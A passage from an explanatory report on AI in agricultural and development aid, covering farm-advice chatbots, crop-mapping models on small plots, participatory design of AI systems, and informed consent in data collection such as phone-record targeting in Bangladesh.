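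Generative chatbots like Farmer.Chat do not yet have results of this kind. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with a planned sample of 3,000. The villages are split equally into four groups, which get Farmer.Chat, a video intended to raise farmers' ambitions, both, or neither. The trial runs until March 2027. Its main outcomes are use of advice, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make their own decisions. Yield, income and food security are secondary outcomes, though they are probably closer to what most families want from the app. A second trial, described in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate, 2026), covers 317 villages and more than 2,600 households and will examine whether AI advice reaches women and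 remote farmers.

Until these trials have results, the large figures in circulation call for caution. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits a WhatsApp service called Virtual Agronomist with yields 1.6 times as high and profits up to 4.7 times as high. The profit figure is a best case, and farmers who choose such a service may differ from those who don't. Collis gave Qian a forecast that AI could raise productivity by 15% and income by as much as 25%, or $160 to $170 per household each season in Africa.

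### Is a lack of information the problem?

Every chatbot of this kind is built on the assumption that farmers do badly partly because they lack information. The funders of the five services say so directly. In *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (2025), a companion to the technical report, the Gates Foundation, GIZ (the German government's development agency) and CLEAR Global (a non-profit that works on language) begin their problem statement by saying that smallholders often lack "localized, timely, and actionable agricultural information".

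*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026), an essay in the magazine In Development, gives the example of a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and asks an app for advice in Kikuyu (also spelled Gikuyu). The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that ruins maize, and recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford. Suppose the spray costs $15 and would save $40 worth of maize. Buying it would be worthwhile, but she can't if she has only $5 to last until harvest. A neighbour may know a cheaper method, such as picking off the caterpillars by hand, but the app will suggest this only if the method is in its documents or the language model learned it in training.

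Pethe contrasts her with farmers in the United States, who can get expert advice and also have crop insurance, soil surveys and a credit system built for farming. Some of the best-known successes of farm advice may therefore be due in good part to the money and services that came with it.

It is unclear how often a lack of money stops users from applying advice. Of the 137 Farmer.Chat users in Kenya who had not applied any advice in the last month, 19% blamed money and 7% said that the recommended material was unavailable. Most said they still planned to act. In the earlier survey of the five services, half of those who had not applied the advice blamed money or the supply of inputs. The comparison is rough because the surveys may have asked the question differently. But people in the earlier survey may also have been poorer, since only 30% had a degree or similar qualification, compared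 with 51% in the later one.

Even so, the case for cheap advice is strong, because the alternative is often very bad. According to Pethe, government advisers reach only about 10% of farm households in India, and they are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare. Shopkeepers who sell seed and chemicals fill part of the gap, but they earn more when they recommend more. Much useful advice also costs little to follow, such as when to sow, how to space plants and when to apply fertiliser the farmer already has. Among the Farmer.Chat users who had acted on an answer, the most common action was choosing a crop at planting time.

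The World Bank argues for what it calls "small AI", meaning affordable tools that solve particular local problems on basic smartphones. Its article *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) quotes Urmila Devi, a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, who used to depend on someone else when something went wrong with her crop and can now photograph it and get advice at once. Maharashtra's chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, answers in local languages, shows where its information comes from, and passed 3 million downloads within a few months. The downloads show demand for such advice, as the Bank says, but many people download an app and use it once, and the article reports no measured effect of this chatbot on incomes.

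Asked whether projects like these repeat the old habit of deciding for poor people what they need, Collis told Qian about a group of women beekeepers in Bihar. At first they did not realise that they had to hold down a button to speak to the app, but ten minutes later they were competing to ask it questions. The story counters the idea that village women can't use AI or don't want to. But although the women chose their questions, someone else had already decided to bring them the chatbot, and they might have wanted a better price for honey first.

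Some recent findings point to prices. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) says that farmers value digital advice more for selling than for growing, and Vota (2026), in *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?*, argues that digital tools raised incomes when they brought farmers a second buyer, which made buyers compete at the farm gate. Developers have begun to connect advice to other services. Maharashtra plans to have its chatbot help farmers fill in forms for government payments. In Kenya, J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a study of a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions and connects farmers with local people who sell farm services. The farmer with armyworm could use it to find someone to treat her field, but she would still need the money to pay them.

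### Small plots in the picture

When a Farmer.Chat user sends a photograph, the software must first identify the crop. One woman told 60 Decibels that she had photographed a diseased avocado and got a reply that avocado was not in the app. Another photographed the insects on her coffee and got no answer. Only 10% of users reported a problem with the app, but about a fifth of those mentioned image recognition.

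Satellite models have the same difficulty on a larger scale, and small mixed plots make it worse. The satellites most often used for crop mapping record land in square pixels that are 10 metres wide at best. The smaller the field, the larger the share of its pixels that lie on the edge. If the sisters' half hectare is square, it is about 7 pixels wide, and 24 of its 49 pixels are on the edge, where they also record some of the path or the neighbour's cassava. A square 50-hectare wheat field is about 70 pixels wide, and only 6% of its pixels are on the edge. The pixels inside the sisters' field are no clearer, because each one blends maize with beans, and a model trained on pure maize has had no examples quite like that.

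The difference shows up in tests. PASTIS, a widely used test of crop-mapping models, covers only mainland France. In October 2026 the research institute Ai2 released a tropical counterpart, PLANTEUR, which is built from the same official register of French farm parcels and covers seven crop classes in six overseas territories, including Réunion and Martinique. Ai2's *A crop-mapping benchmark for the tropics* reports that every method, including Ai2's own, scored substantially lower than on PASTIS, and that each model lost about half its accuracy on an island left out of its training data. Small plots may be one reason, but the crops, cloud cover and terrain differ too. PLANTEUR also gives each parcel a single crop class, like the "main crop" field on the sisters' form, so a high score would not show that a model can recognise a mixture of crops.

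Predicting yields is harder still. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) uses 6,404 observations of maize fields in five African countries. The researchers trained models on four countries and tested them on the fifth, and scored the result by

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the measured yield of field i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average measured yield. A perfect model scores 1. A model that gives every field the average yield scores 0. All nine combinations that the researchers tried scored below 0, and the best, which used a general satellite model called Prithvi-EO, scored −0.027. In a new country, then, even the best combination was slightly worse than writing down the national average for every field.

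Within one country, the same methods did moderately well. The paper attributes the failure across borders to differences in yields rather than poor image features. If similar-looking fields produce 1,500 kg per hectare in one country and 3,000 kg in the next, perhaps because farmers there use more fertiliser, a model trained in the first will be wrong in the second even with good image features. Better satellite models may therefore not solve the problem without measured harvests from the new country. Those measurements also need a consistent rule for the area under maize, since on mixed plots the choice of rule alone can nearly double the calculated yield.

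*AI Mapping for Small-Scale Farm Transformation*, from the environmental research organisation WRI, describes existing mapping models as largely untested where farms are small and irregular and grow several crops together. WRI is building an open-source tool to map the boundaries of African farms under two hectares.

Chandran (2026), in *Western AI Models “Fail Spectacularly” in Farms and Forests Abroad*, an article for the technology magazine Rest of World, reports that the scientist Catherine Nakalembe, working in western Kenya, had plenty of satellite images but no AI that could recognise the local crops in them. She fitted cameras to the helmets of dozens of volunteers, who collected over 5 million pictures in two weeks, and trained image-recognition software to identify maize, beans and cassava.

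### Borrow a model or build one?

Few projects have someone like Nakalembe, and many will adapt a general model instead. *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, an IFPRI article by Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia, compares two approaches. In the first, a company adds an existing language model to a farm app, which is quick and fairly cheap. Farmers can influence the tone of the answers, the examples, and when the app should send them to a human adviser, but they can't change what the model learned. In the second, a company builds a system from local soil and climate data and farmers' own knowledge. Farmers can then help decide what counts as a healthy plant or a serious pest attack, and what accuracy means. This approach costs more and requires more of farmers, who need to understand where the data came from and what might be missing.

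Collis told Qian that general models suit large farms better, because most of the farming material on the internet comes from such farms, and that the models often do badly on smallholders' practical questions. Agronomists in his own project did give general models high marks, but they were marking answers to self-contained questions in English, and smallholders often ask incomplete ones. Wang Yaojun of China Agricultural University, whose team has built a specialised chatbot for Kenyan smallholders, told Qian that the model has to infer from a farmer's profile what he probably meant. A specialised model can thus involve as many outside decisions as a general one, and may add another, because the team decides what a typical farmer with that profile wants to know.

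The five services in Kenya and Bihar fall between the two approaches, since they combine general language models with chosen local documents. This may be the most practical way to include local knowledge. Developers can add a village's armyworm remedy to these documents without training a model, and change it if it proves wrong. Training a model locally is often impractical. *Data and local initiatives in Africa* (2026), from France's agricultural research institute INRAE, lists limited access to powerful servers and a lack of large digitised datasets among the obstacles.

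Farmers prefer short, practical advice, but Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues warn that farmers given no explanation have nothing to question and can only trust the answer or ignore it. MahaVISTAAR's practice of naming its source is a sensible compromise. "Spray now, according to the state agricultural university" is hardly longer than "spray now", and it shows the farmer whom to question.

### Who can leave?

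In February 2026 the International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems (IPES-Food), a think tank, warned in its report *Head in the Cloud* that small farmers risk becoming dependent on large suppliers. *Big tech ‘leave poor farmers sidelined’ in AI revolution* (2026), an article on the news site SciDev.Net, summarises the report. The report's lead author, Lim Li Ching, says that agricultural and technology companies are building expensive tools for large industrial farms, and that most smallholders cannot afford the subscriptions and constant internet access these tools require. Farmers who do sign up find it hard to leave without losing their data and decision-making tools. Over time, a few companies come to influence what people plant and how they grow it.

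A spokesperson for Bayer, which sells seed and pesticides, replied that digital tools help farmers cope with unpredictable weather and that the company combines farmers' knowledge with data. She added that farmers are free to choose their technologies and products.

The warning about price applies better to precision farming than to chatbots. Farmer.Chat's users complain about paying for mobile data, not about a subscription, and its builders can replace one language model with another because the parts are separate. IPES-Food accepts that open-source tools under local control can help smallholders, and asks whether a tool adds to farmers' knowledge and independence or replaces them. It praises China's Farmers' Seed Network, in which farmers and researchers develop seeds together, and a Peruvian project that has conserved more than 1,000 native potato varieties.

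Bayer's reply holds only where farmers have other options. In the Kenyan survey, 87% of Farmer.Chat's users said they could not easily find a good alternative to it. 60 Decibels presents this as a sign that the app is unique in its market, but it also means that these farmers would struggle to replace it if the service changed or donors stopped funding it. Collis and colleagues write that the documents need continual checking and updating, and that the cost of recruiting users must be affordable after the first funding runs out. Farmers would keep what they had already learned from the app, but they could not update its manuals themselves.

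## Why are the categories set outside, and what would sharing the decision mean?

In most of these cases, people who live far from the village chose the category. India's agriculture ministry defined farmers as landholders, economists defined poverty as low consumption, and an insurer and Malawian officials agreed on the wrong type of maize. They had practical reasons, some of which would persuade almost anyone doing the same job.

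Funders want to compare countries. A donor that pays for cash grants in both Togo and Bangladesh can compare the two programmes only if "poor" means roughly the same thing in both. People at a village meeting can judge which of 50 households is poorest, but not whether their village is poorer than one in another country.

Governments need one national rule to draw up a budget. Indian officials, for example, can estimate the cost of the yearly cash payment to landowning families from land records. If each village used its own definition of a farmer, nobody would know the total cost until every village had finished its list, and a village could get more money by widening its definition. One rule also lets a family compare its treatment with that of a similar family in the next district.

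Old records are cheap to reuse because somebody has already paid for them, but developers who reuse them usually end up with a system shaped by the records' original purpose. AgriStack, for example, started from land records, so it is good at identifying landowners.

Models also need many examples of each label. Suppose the two sisters' ministry let farmers describe each field in their own words. Ten thousand records might contain several hundred different descriptions, many used for only one or two fields, and a model can learn very little from one or two examples. A developer would have to merge the descriptions into perhaps a dozen groups, and would probably do so without asking the farmers. An open-ended question on the form would therefore not be enough to let farmers decide the categories.

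These reasons would hold even if everyone involved cared only about the villagers, but the way projects are funded adds another. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, government agencies and international organisations about 14 projects that applied AI to social problems. One interviewee's organisation had sent a technology company several ideas for a grant, and the company funded one that was not the organisation's priority. Another described building a data platform for a funder "with all the things the funder wants to see in it". Some grants lasted three months or a year, which favours work that a team can finish quickly.

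### The argument against outside categories

Critics object to this arrangement on grounds that go beyond mistakes in particular systems. Their argument has four steps:

- A category serves a purpose, and somebody chooses it for that purpose.
- The people who choose it do not bear the cost when it is wrong.
- The people who bear the cost cannot change it.
- The arrangement is therefore unjust, even when the model's predictions are accurate.

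The conclusion also needs an assumption that critics tend to leave unstated, that people are owed some say over rules that can cause them large losses. Most people accept this for taxes and land law. If it also holds for AI systems, better accuracy does not answer the complaint. The model in the sisters' case was within 2% of its label, but the label left out their beans.

The factual claims about who is harmed by a category and who can change it hold better in some cases than in others. Malawi's government had approved the reference crop and lost out when the insurance at first paid nothing, although its officials did not go hungry. In Madhya Pradesh, farmers' protests changed the token system but not the definition of a farmer. The argument is strongest for people like the tenant's wife, who isn't listed in the system and so has no record to complain about.

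Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, makes a version of the argument about companies, comparing Western technology firms to colonial powers. She objects that technologists hold the "power to sort, categorize, and order human activity." Her example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images. She says this made the company the judge of what counts as knowledge about where Africans live.

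Birhane also argues that a problem defined in one society may be the wrong problem in another. She cites breast cancer research which found that mammograms, though successful in rich countries, do little to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, seek help later and have fewer treatments available. Physical examination works better there, and an AI system that read mammograms perfectly would not change that. Her account fits companies better than it fits AgriStack, which a government runs. She says she is rejecting a business model, and that AI can be useful in Africa even when it comes from the West.

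In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They distinguish metropoles, where power is concentrated, from peripheries, which have less. A government ministry, a donor or a company can be a metropole. They argue that AI projects for development risk repeating the paternalism of earlier aid, and propose developing systems together with the communities that will use them.

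Their clearest example of a harmful proxy is a model in the United States that used patients' costs to stand in for healthcare need and rejected Black patients more often than white ones. A periphery can therefore lie inside a rich country. allAfrica's *Digital Agriculture At a Crossroads* summarises a 2025 study in which Fairbairn and colleagues make a similar charge against digital farm platforms, that they reproduce colonial-era power relations. But history alone cannot show that a present-day category is wrong. A colonial-era rule may work well and a recent one may not, so each needs checking.

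Philosophers explain the problem differently, as "epistemic injustice", Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) sets out her two forms. Testimonial injustice happens when listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice, as when clinics discount women's accounts of their own pain. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people lack the means to make sense of their own experience.

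Neither kind of injustice quite fits the sisters. They know what they grow and the enumerator believes them, but the form has nowhere to put their answer. *Equity Bias* (2026) adapts the idea to AI by placing the lack in the system, which cannot interpret some people's experiences. Kristie Dotson's term "contributory injustice" is closer still. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) defines it as what happens when others dismiss people's interpretations or force them through a dominant framework. Recording "maize with beans" as "maize" is an example. This version best explains how an accurate prediction could still wrong someone, though it gives little sense of how serious the wrong is. Losing a bag of fertiliser would probably matter more to the sisters than a poor description of their field.

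### What can be said for common categories

Showing that one group gets less than another often requires a common category. Officials can calculate women's share of India's Farmer IDs, and compare it between states, because the registry uses one definition of a farmer. If every village had its own definition, a low share might reflect discrimination or just a different definition. Birhane makes a similar point about Ethiopia. She says that nobody has yet properly mapped gender inequality there through data, and that such data would help policy makers and local campaigners.

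Categories set by a village can also reflect its hierarchy. In many Indian villages a few castes own most of the land and dominate public meetings, while Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable, work for them. A meeting there might define farmers as the people who own fields, and regard the Dalit family that sows them as labourers and the owner's wife as a helper. An outside rule that counted anyone who sows a field as a farmer would then be fairer. The ranking meetings in Indonesia and Bangladesh showed little sign of elite capture, but they were giving out small sums.

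Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) favour participation, but in *Power to the People?* they accept that the word "community" can hide differences in power. They point out that British officials in Africa in the 1920s ruled through chiefs and claimed that this supposed local participation made their rule legitimate.

Building a system at home does not solve the problem either. Kenya's planned biometric ID required documents, such as a birth certificate, that some ethnic and religious minorities have long struggled to get, and Birhane warned that it could leave them effectively stateless. India also designed its own system, AgriStack. For similar reasons, Mohamed and colleagues caution against dividing the world into "West and the rest". The important distance is between the person who picks a category and the person who lives with it, and it can be large even within one district.

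People at the periphery may also have more influence than the critics suggest. In a November 2025 talk in Bengaluru, published by Bot Populi, the speaker argued that the story of data colonialism can distract from local agency. Much of the world is not yet in anyone's dataset, farm research data are scattered and incompatible, and governments and scientists can still decide what to share and on what terms. This applies to ministries and research institutes, but the sisters have much less to bargain with.

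Another reply is that elected bodies should make these choices. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by companies or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics. A state assembly that votes on whether tenants count as farmers has a better claim to decide than 30 people in a workshop. But voters never see many of the choices that matter, such as the 120-day maize in Malawi's contract or the rule for dividing a mixed plot.

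Together these replies show that a category is not better just because it is local. They do much less to answer the complaint that the people affected by a category's errors cannot change it. A common category can still serve its purpose even if a tenant or a mixed-crop farmer can challenge it.

### Which decision is open, and how much say do people have?

Project leaders use "participation" for anything from a phone survey to full control, so it helps to ask of any project which decision is open to people (the problem, the schema, the label, the test or the use) and how much say they have in it.

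In the sisters' case, the ministry could inform them that it will record their field as maize. It could consult them by asking how they would describe the field, and remain free to ignore the answer. It could decide jointly with farmers' representatives, and put no crop list in the form until they had agreed to it. Or it could let the sisters refuse, and keep their field out of the dataset without losing their fertiliser.

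This grid simplifies earlier frameworks. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation ran from token gestures to citizen control. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues distinguish consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the process, and add that ownership is not always the right goal. Roberts and Zheng, in *Datafication, Dehumanisation and Participatory Development*, describe a "participation cube", which records who takes part, at what stage and with how much control. Who takes part always matters, because a ministry could decide everything jointly with landowners and still give tenants no more say than before.

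The table places three projects on the grid. The Zambian drought index was built from villagers' lists of bad years. Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who build translation software for African languages. Te Hiku is a New Zealand project in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. The accounts of Masakhane and Te Hiku come from Birhane and colleagues.

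| Decision | Zambia's drought index | Masakhane | Te Hiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The organisers had already chosen drought insurance | Members decide jointly | The community decides |
| Schema | The designers chose one list of bad years per district | Members decide jointly | The community decides |
| Label | Villagers name bad years and experts settle the list | Members supply and annotate the text | Speakers record and annotate |
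| Test | Experts compare the index with official yields | Members evaluate the translations | The community decides |
| Use | The government and insurers decide | Anyone can use the public results | The community can refuse |

Zambia's meetings had wide reach but affected only one decision. Masakhane's members vote on meeting agendas and can object to plans. The group produced 46 benchmarks, including ones for translation from English into 39 African languages. But once the results are public, a company can build a product from them and owe the speakers nothing. The Māori community kept its recordings from companies for this reason. It set its own rules for the data and insists that Māori people build any technology that uses the recordings and be the first to benefit from it.

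The ability to refuse a system does not simply increase with one's say in it. A farmer can delete a chatbot without having had a say in what it recommends, while a Masakhane member has a large say in the software but cannot stop others from using it. Both projects in the right-hand columns also concern language. Speakers of a language know when a translation is bad, so they can run the test themselves. Villagers would find it harder to test a rainfall model, though they could check which maize it assumes.

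### Participatory rural appraisal and its critics

People working in rural development had much of this argument before AI. In the late 1970s, researchers who distrusted both long questionnaires and quick official visits began to use rapid rural appraisal, which relied on short field stays, semi-structured conversations and direct observation, though outsiders still did the analysis. By the early 1990s, practitioners in countries including Kenya and India had developed this method into participatory rural appraisal, in which villagers do the analysis themselves.

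Robert Chambers of the Institute of Development Studies in England did most to make participatory rural appraisal known. Villagers might draw a map of their fields and wells on the ground with sticks and coloured powder, use seeds to make a calendar of the hungry months, or sort cards to rank households by wealth. The facilitator was supposed to hand over the stick and keep quiet. Chambers argued that villagers could map, count and rank far better than professionals had assumed, and that the professionals' behaviour had hidden this. The ranking meetings with cards and string in Indonesia and Bangladesh use a method of this kind.

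The approach also drew on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda, who wanted poor people to study the causes of their poverty and act against them. Aid agencies had a more practical reason to adopt it, which was that it could make projects work better. Roberts and Zheng cite a study of 121 rural water projects which found strong evidence that greater involvement of the intended users improved results. That finding is encouraging, but part of the link may arise because better-organised villages are better both at taking part and at maintaining pumps.

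As the large agencies adopted participation, much of it became routine. The best-known attack is *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, a 2001 collection edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari. Its contributors argued that facilitators could override villages' existing ways of making decisions, that group discussion could strengthen people who were already powerful, and that participatory methods were crowding out others. A public meeting can also make an outsider's plan look like the village's own.

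David Mosse, an anthropologist who had worked on a farming project in western India, made one of the most useful criticisms in that book: the needs that villagers expressed came to match what the project could supply. People learn quickly what a visitor has to offer. If a ministry known for fertiliser asks the sisters to map their problems, they will probably mention fertiliser. They will have drawn a map that confirms the ministry's plan, but the category will still have come from outside.

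These criticisms are not an argument for returning to distant experts, and defenders of participation accepted many of them. Roberts and Zheng report that Sam Hickey and Giles Mohan replied that participation can still transform development if marginalised people gain real power over how projects are designed, planned and evaluated. Giving people that power is much more demanding than holding a good meeting with them.

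AI researchers mostly trace participation to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where trade unions and computer scientists worked together so that workers could influence the machines entering their workplaces. According to Birhane and colleagues, large American companies then adopted similar methods to make better office products, and had no need to give participants any power. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that this change lost the idea that a community needs authority of its own, which the institution does not grant and cannot withdraw. Farmers whom a ministry invites to a workshop usually lack the authority that the Scandinavian unions had.

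### When do AI projects bring people in?

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as the way the system explains its output. Only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them influence the model, for instance its features or what it optimises. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected participants' preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

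None of the 80 let participants rule out AI, partly because a project that gave up on AI would rarely appear as an AI paper. The clinic project in Pasig City, which dropped its prediction plan in favour of flagging missed appointments, would probably not have counted. The sample is academic and ranges from robots to social welfare, so it is only indirect evidence about rural programmes.

Later reviews reach similar conclusions, though not all independently. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) relies on Delgado and colleagues for its claim that most participation comes after the core decisions. It also reports a 2023 study by Corbett and colleagues, which placed recent projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that most only inform or consult. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also describes expert institutions defining the problem, choosing the metrics and controlling the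 updates, while the public gives feedback.

*Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects. Of these, 85 (65%) document participation in formulating the problem, compared with the 10% in the earlier study whose participants shaped scope and purpose. The difference probably comes largely from how projects were selected. The map includes only projects in which participants had a documented influence, and 39 of them are community-led, while the earlier study included any paper that used participatory methods. The map therefore shows that early participation is feasible, but not how common it is.

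Both counts show little participation in the middle of the process. Only 9 of the 131 projects document participation in developing the model, 16 in training it, and 37 in collecting data. In these stages the team chooses the unit of record, the proxy and the rule for computing the label, though developers may regard the work as too technical for outsiders. A farmer who helped define the problem as hunger could still end up with a model that predicts maize yield.

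The evidence closest to rural aid is a review, described by Roberts and Zheng, of 49 projects in which humanitarian agencies used predictive analytics, for example to anticipate food shortages or refugee movements. None of the projects gave affected people a decision-making role across its stages.

Outside institutions often control how AI is tested as well. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings. African participants often supplied data, language skills and test tasks, while outside institutions controlled the evaluation framework and the computing it needed. Where Africans led the design but others controlled the computing, they were at most partly independent. A village that wanted to test a drought model would probably face a greater obstacle, because a farmers' group has far fewer resources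 than a national institute.

Some people take part in AI without having any say in it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation, and as justice, meaning long partnerships of mutual benefit. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern computer vision, is an example of participation as work. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked its roughly 14 million pictures, but the researchers had taken the categories from an existing database of English words. India's crop surveyors are in a similar position when they choose a crop from a menu. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", when a company or agency uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They argue this from examples and do not measure how often it happens.

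### Why people come in late

Consultation costs money each time, while software appeals to its makers because it costs little to copy. Sloane and colleagues think this is a basic conflict. A team that has worked out a crop list with farmers in one district would have to start again in the next, and the budget rarely allows that.

Careers and timetables also limit how far participation goes. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had run participatory projects. Many said they had wanted to take participation further, but management set the targets in companies, and university projects had to fit a semester, a grant or a tenure deadline. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) reports that some research teams split into one group that dealt with the community and another that built the system, so the people who chose the features might never meet the people those features described. One interviewee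 in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) said that partners lose the incentive to see a project through when early discussions settle on a problem that is solvable but not central to their work.

Participation also takes time and effort. A single ranking meeting tired Indonesian villagers, and a full say over schema, label and test would take many days. One researcher in *RelAItionship Building* worried about placing an undue burden on community groups. A village might reasonably prefer to settle one important choice, such as who counts as a farmer, and leave the rest to others, provided it could reopen those choices when something went wrong.

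The local organisations in the study by Lin and colleagues gathered data, explained the local landscape to engineers and persuaded suspicious villagers to take part. One of them measured grass by hand at about a thousand points for a model of pasture quality, but the technical support stopped when a year's funding ended. Only two of the 14 projects reached real use. The technical teams could often still publish a paper, but most of the organisations had expected a working tool.

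One interviewee wanted research institutes to "come to us first" and ask what their organisation needed before choosing a method. Both successful projects worked this way. One was a chatbot that answered farmers' requests for information, and the organisation's staff insisted on training so they could run it after the university partner left. The other helped government agencies detect election misinformation. It used a simple linear regression because the organisation had helped choose the solution and did not want a tool that only specialists could maintain.

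The interviews suggest that early control by the organisations helps but is not enough. The organisations had started seven of the 14 projects, and two of those seven came into use, compared with none of the other seven. These numbers are small, and only 14 of the 50 organisations contacted replied. The interviewees also worked for intermediaries between villagers and developers, and such staff may know a village well and still choose categories that suit their own reporting. Lin and colleagues did not interview the farmers who used the chatbot.

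A few projects have opened the decision that Delgado and colleagues found closed in all 80 papers. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops on news coverage of gender-related violence, in which the organisers left open whether AI should have any role. Participants had many ideas for tools but worried about false information and stories that all sounded alike, and one hoped the process might make the AI system unnecessary. In *Co-Producing AI* (2025), participants in four workshops wanted the people who bear the consequences of a system to have the right to make decisions about it, and the resulting design process includes a community veto.

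A veto is easiest to use when nothing else depends on the system. The workshop participants could have dropped their tool and gone on criticising the newspapers. A farmer in Madhya Pradesh who refused a Farmer ID would have to ask a revenue officer to approve an exception to get fertiliser.

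## What do people agree to when their data are collected?

A villager often first encounters an AI system when a surveyor or an app asks for her information, and she agrees or refuses. Ethics committees judge her answer by rules that come largely from medicine. The best known is the Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 after trying doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first rule is that the subject must agree voluntarily.

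Informed consent has four main conditions. The person must understand the request, know its purpose, be able to refuse without serious loss, and be able to withdraw later. Suppose the enumerator who visits the two sisters reads them a sentence saying the ministry will use their answers "to improve agricultural services" and asks them to agree.

The sisters may understand every word and still not know that a model will estimate the yields of fields like theirs. The enumerator could explain this, but if the ministry pays him for each completed form, he has a reason to hurry. Refusing is awkward because he has probably come with the village head, whose signature the sisters need for other things, and because they may have seen earlier surveys used to draw up lists for aid.

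The ministry itself may not know all the purposes, because an insurer might ask for the yield data two years later. If it states a narrow purpose, it will have to send the enumerator back to ask again. A broad purpose would permit almost any use, so the sisters would learn very little about what they were agreeing to.

To withdraw, the sisters would need to know whom to call. Even if they did withdraw, retraining the model without their row of data would hardly change it. Withdrawal can protect their privacy, but it gives them no influence over how the model treats their field.

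### Why people agree to bad terms

Richard Heeks, who studies digital technology in poorer countries, has asked why people join systems in which a stronger party takes most of the value. He answers that they do not know the consequences, are compelled to join, or have no better choice.

For the Bangladesh study of cash grants, Aiken and colleagues asked 1,100 people in October 2024 how they thought the phone-based programme had picked its recipients. The paper prints ten randomly chosen answers, all from people who said they didn't know. One explained, "I don't know how they decided because no one told me about it." These answers don't prove that the original consent was poor, since about a year and a half had passed and some of the ten may never have taken part in the first survey. But people who don't know that a model ranked them can hardly object to the ranking. Farmers who use apps also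 often have to share data without learning who can see the data or whether they affect eligibility for subsidies, insurance or credit, according to Ogunyiola in *Beyond the algorithm*.

India's Farmer ID can be compulsory in practice even though no law requires farmers to enrol. In Madhya Pradesh, a farmer who declines it must apply for an exception to buy subsidised fertiliser. Aadhaar, the biometric number behind Farmer ID, began as a voluntary scheme. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the state to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, though it struck down some other compulsory uses.

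As an example of farmers lacking a better choice, Ogunyiola points to Kenyan platforms that bundle seed and fertiliser, credit and crop sales. A farmer who dislikes what such a platform does with her data can leave, but she may lose her loan and her buyer.

A clearer explanation would help the people in Bangladesh, but it would do little for the farmer in Madhya Pradesh, who may understand the terms and still need the fertiliser. Ramachandran's non-denial rule for AgriStack would help him more. The Kenyan farmer needs a rival lender or a right to take her records elsewhere.

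### Phone records in Cox's Bazar

The researchers in Bangladesh took far more care over consent and privacy than most aid programmes are likely to. Phone records are sensitive. They list who called whom, when, for how long and near which phone mast, though not what anyone said. The team handled them in five steps:

1. Bangladesh's telecom regulator gave permission, and ethics committees at Berkeley and the University of Dhaka approved the plan.
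2. The surveyed households agreed that the team could use their answers and phone records to decide who would get cash.
3. The researchers sent the four phone companies a list of numbers and a program. Company staff who already had access to the records ran it on their own premises, turning each number's activity into summary statistics.
4. The staff merged these statistics with encrypted survey answers and removed the identifying details. The merged data went to an isolated server at a2i, a government digital agency, where the researchers did their analysis.
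5. Once the model had chosen the households, a2i sent the companies a list of coded phone numbers. The companies decoded them and gave the real numbers to GiveDirectly, the charity that paid the grants.

Under this arrangement, the researchers, the charity and the government did not see the raw records, and the phone companies could not read the survey answers. A leak from the server would have exposed statistics without names.

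Aiken and colleagues call the merged data fully anonymous, which seems a little strong. The programme had to find the chosen households again to pay them, so a2i held the codes and the companies could decode them. People's privacy therefore depended on a2i and the companies keeping their information apart.

Nobody asked the people on the other end of the calls for their consent, although the model's statistics included the number of different contacts. The harm to them was probably small, because the companies already held the records and only totals left the building. The paper also describes consent by household, and some households gave several numbers, so one person may have agreed on behalf of a spouse or a grown son.

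It is also unclear how many households agreed. The paper describes consent from surveyed households, which numbered 5,006, but its timeline shows call records for all 106,000 households in the census. GiveDirectly used the census to register people for the programme and may have asked for their consent then.

Even this much would be hard to repeat in a national programme. The phone method saves money by avoiding visits. Asking each of Bangladesh's 41 million households in person would cost about $51 million at Cox's Bazar prices, while some of the government's cash programmes have budgets of only about $10 million. A text message would cost far less, but few people would learn from it what they were agreeing to.

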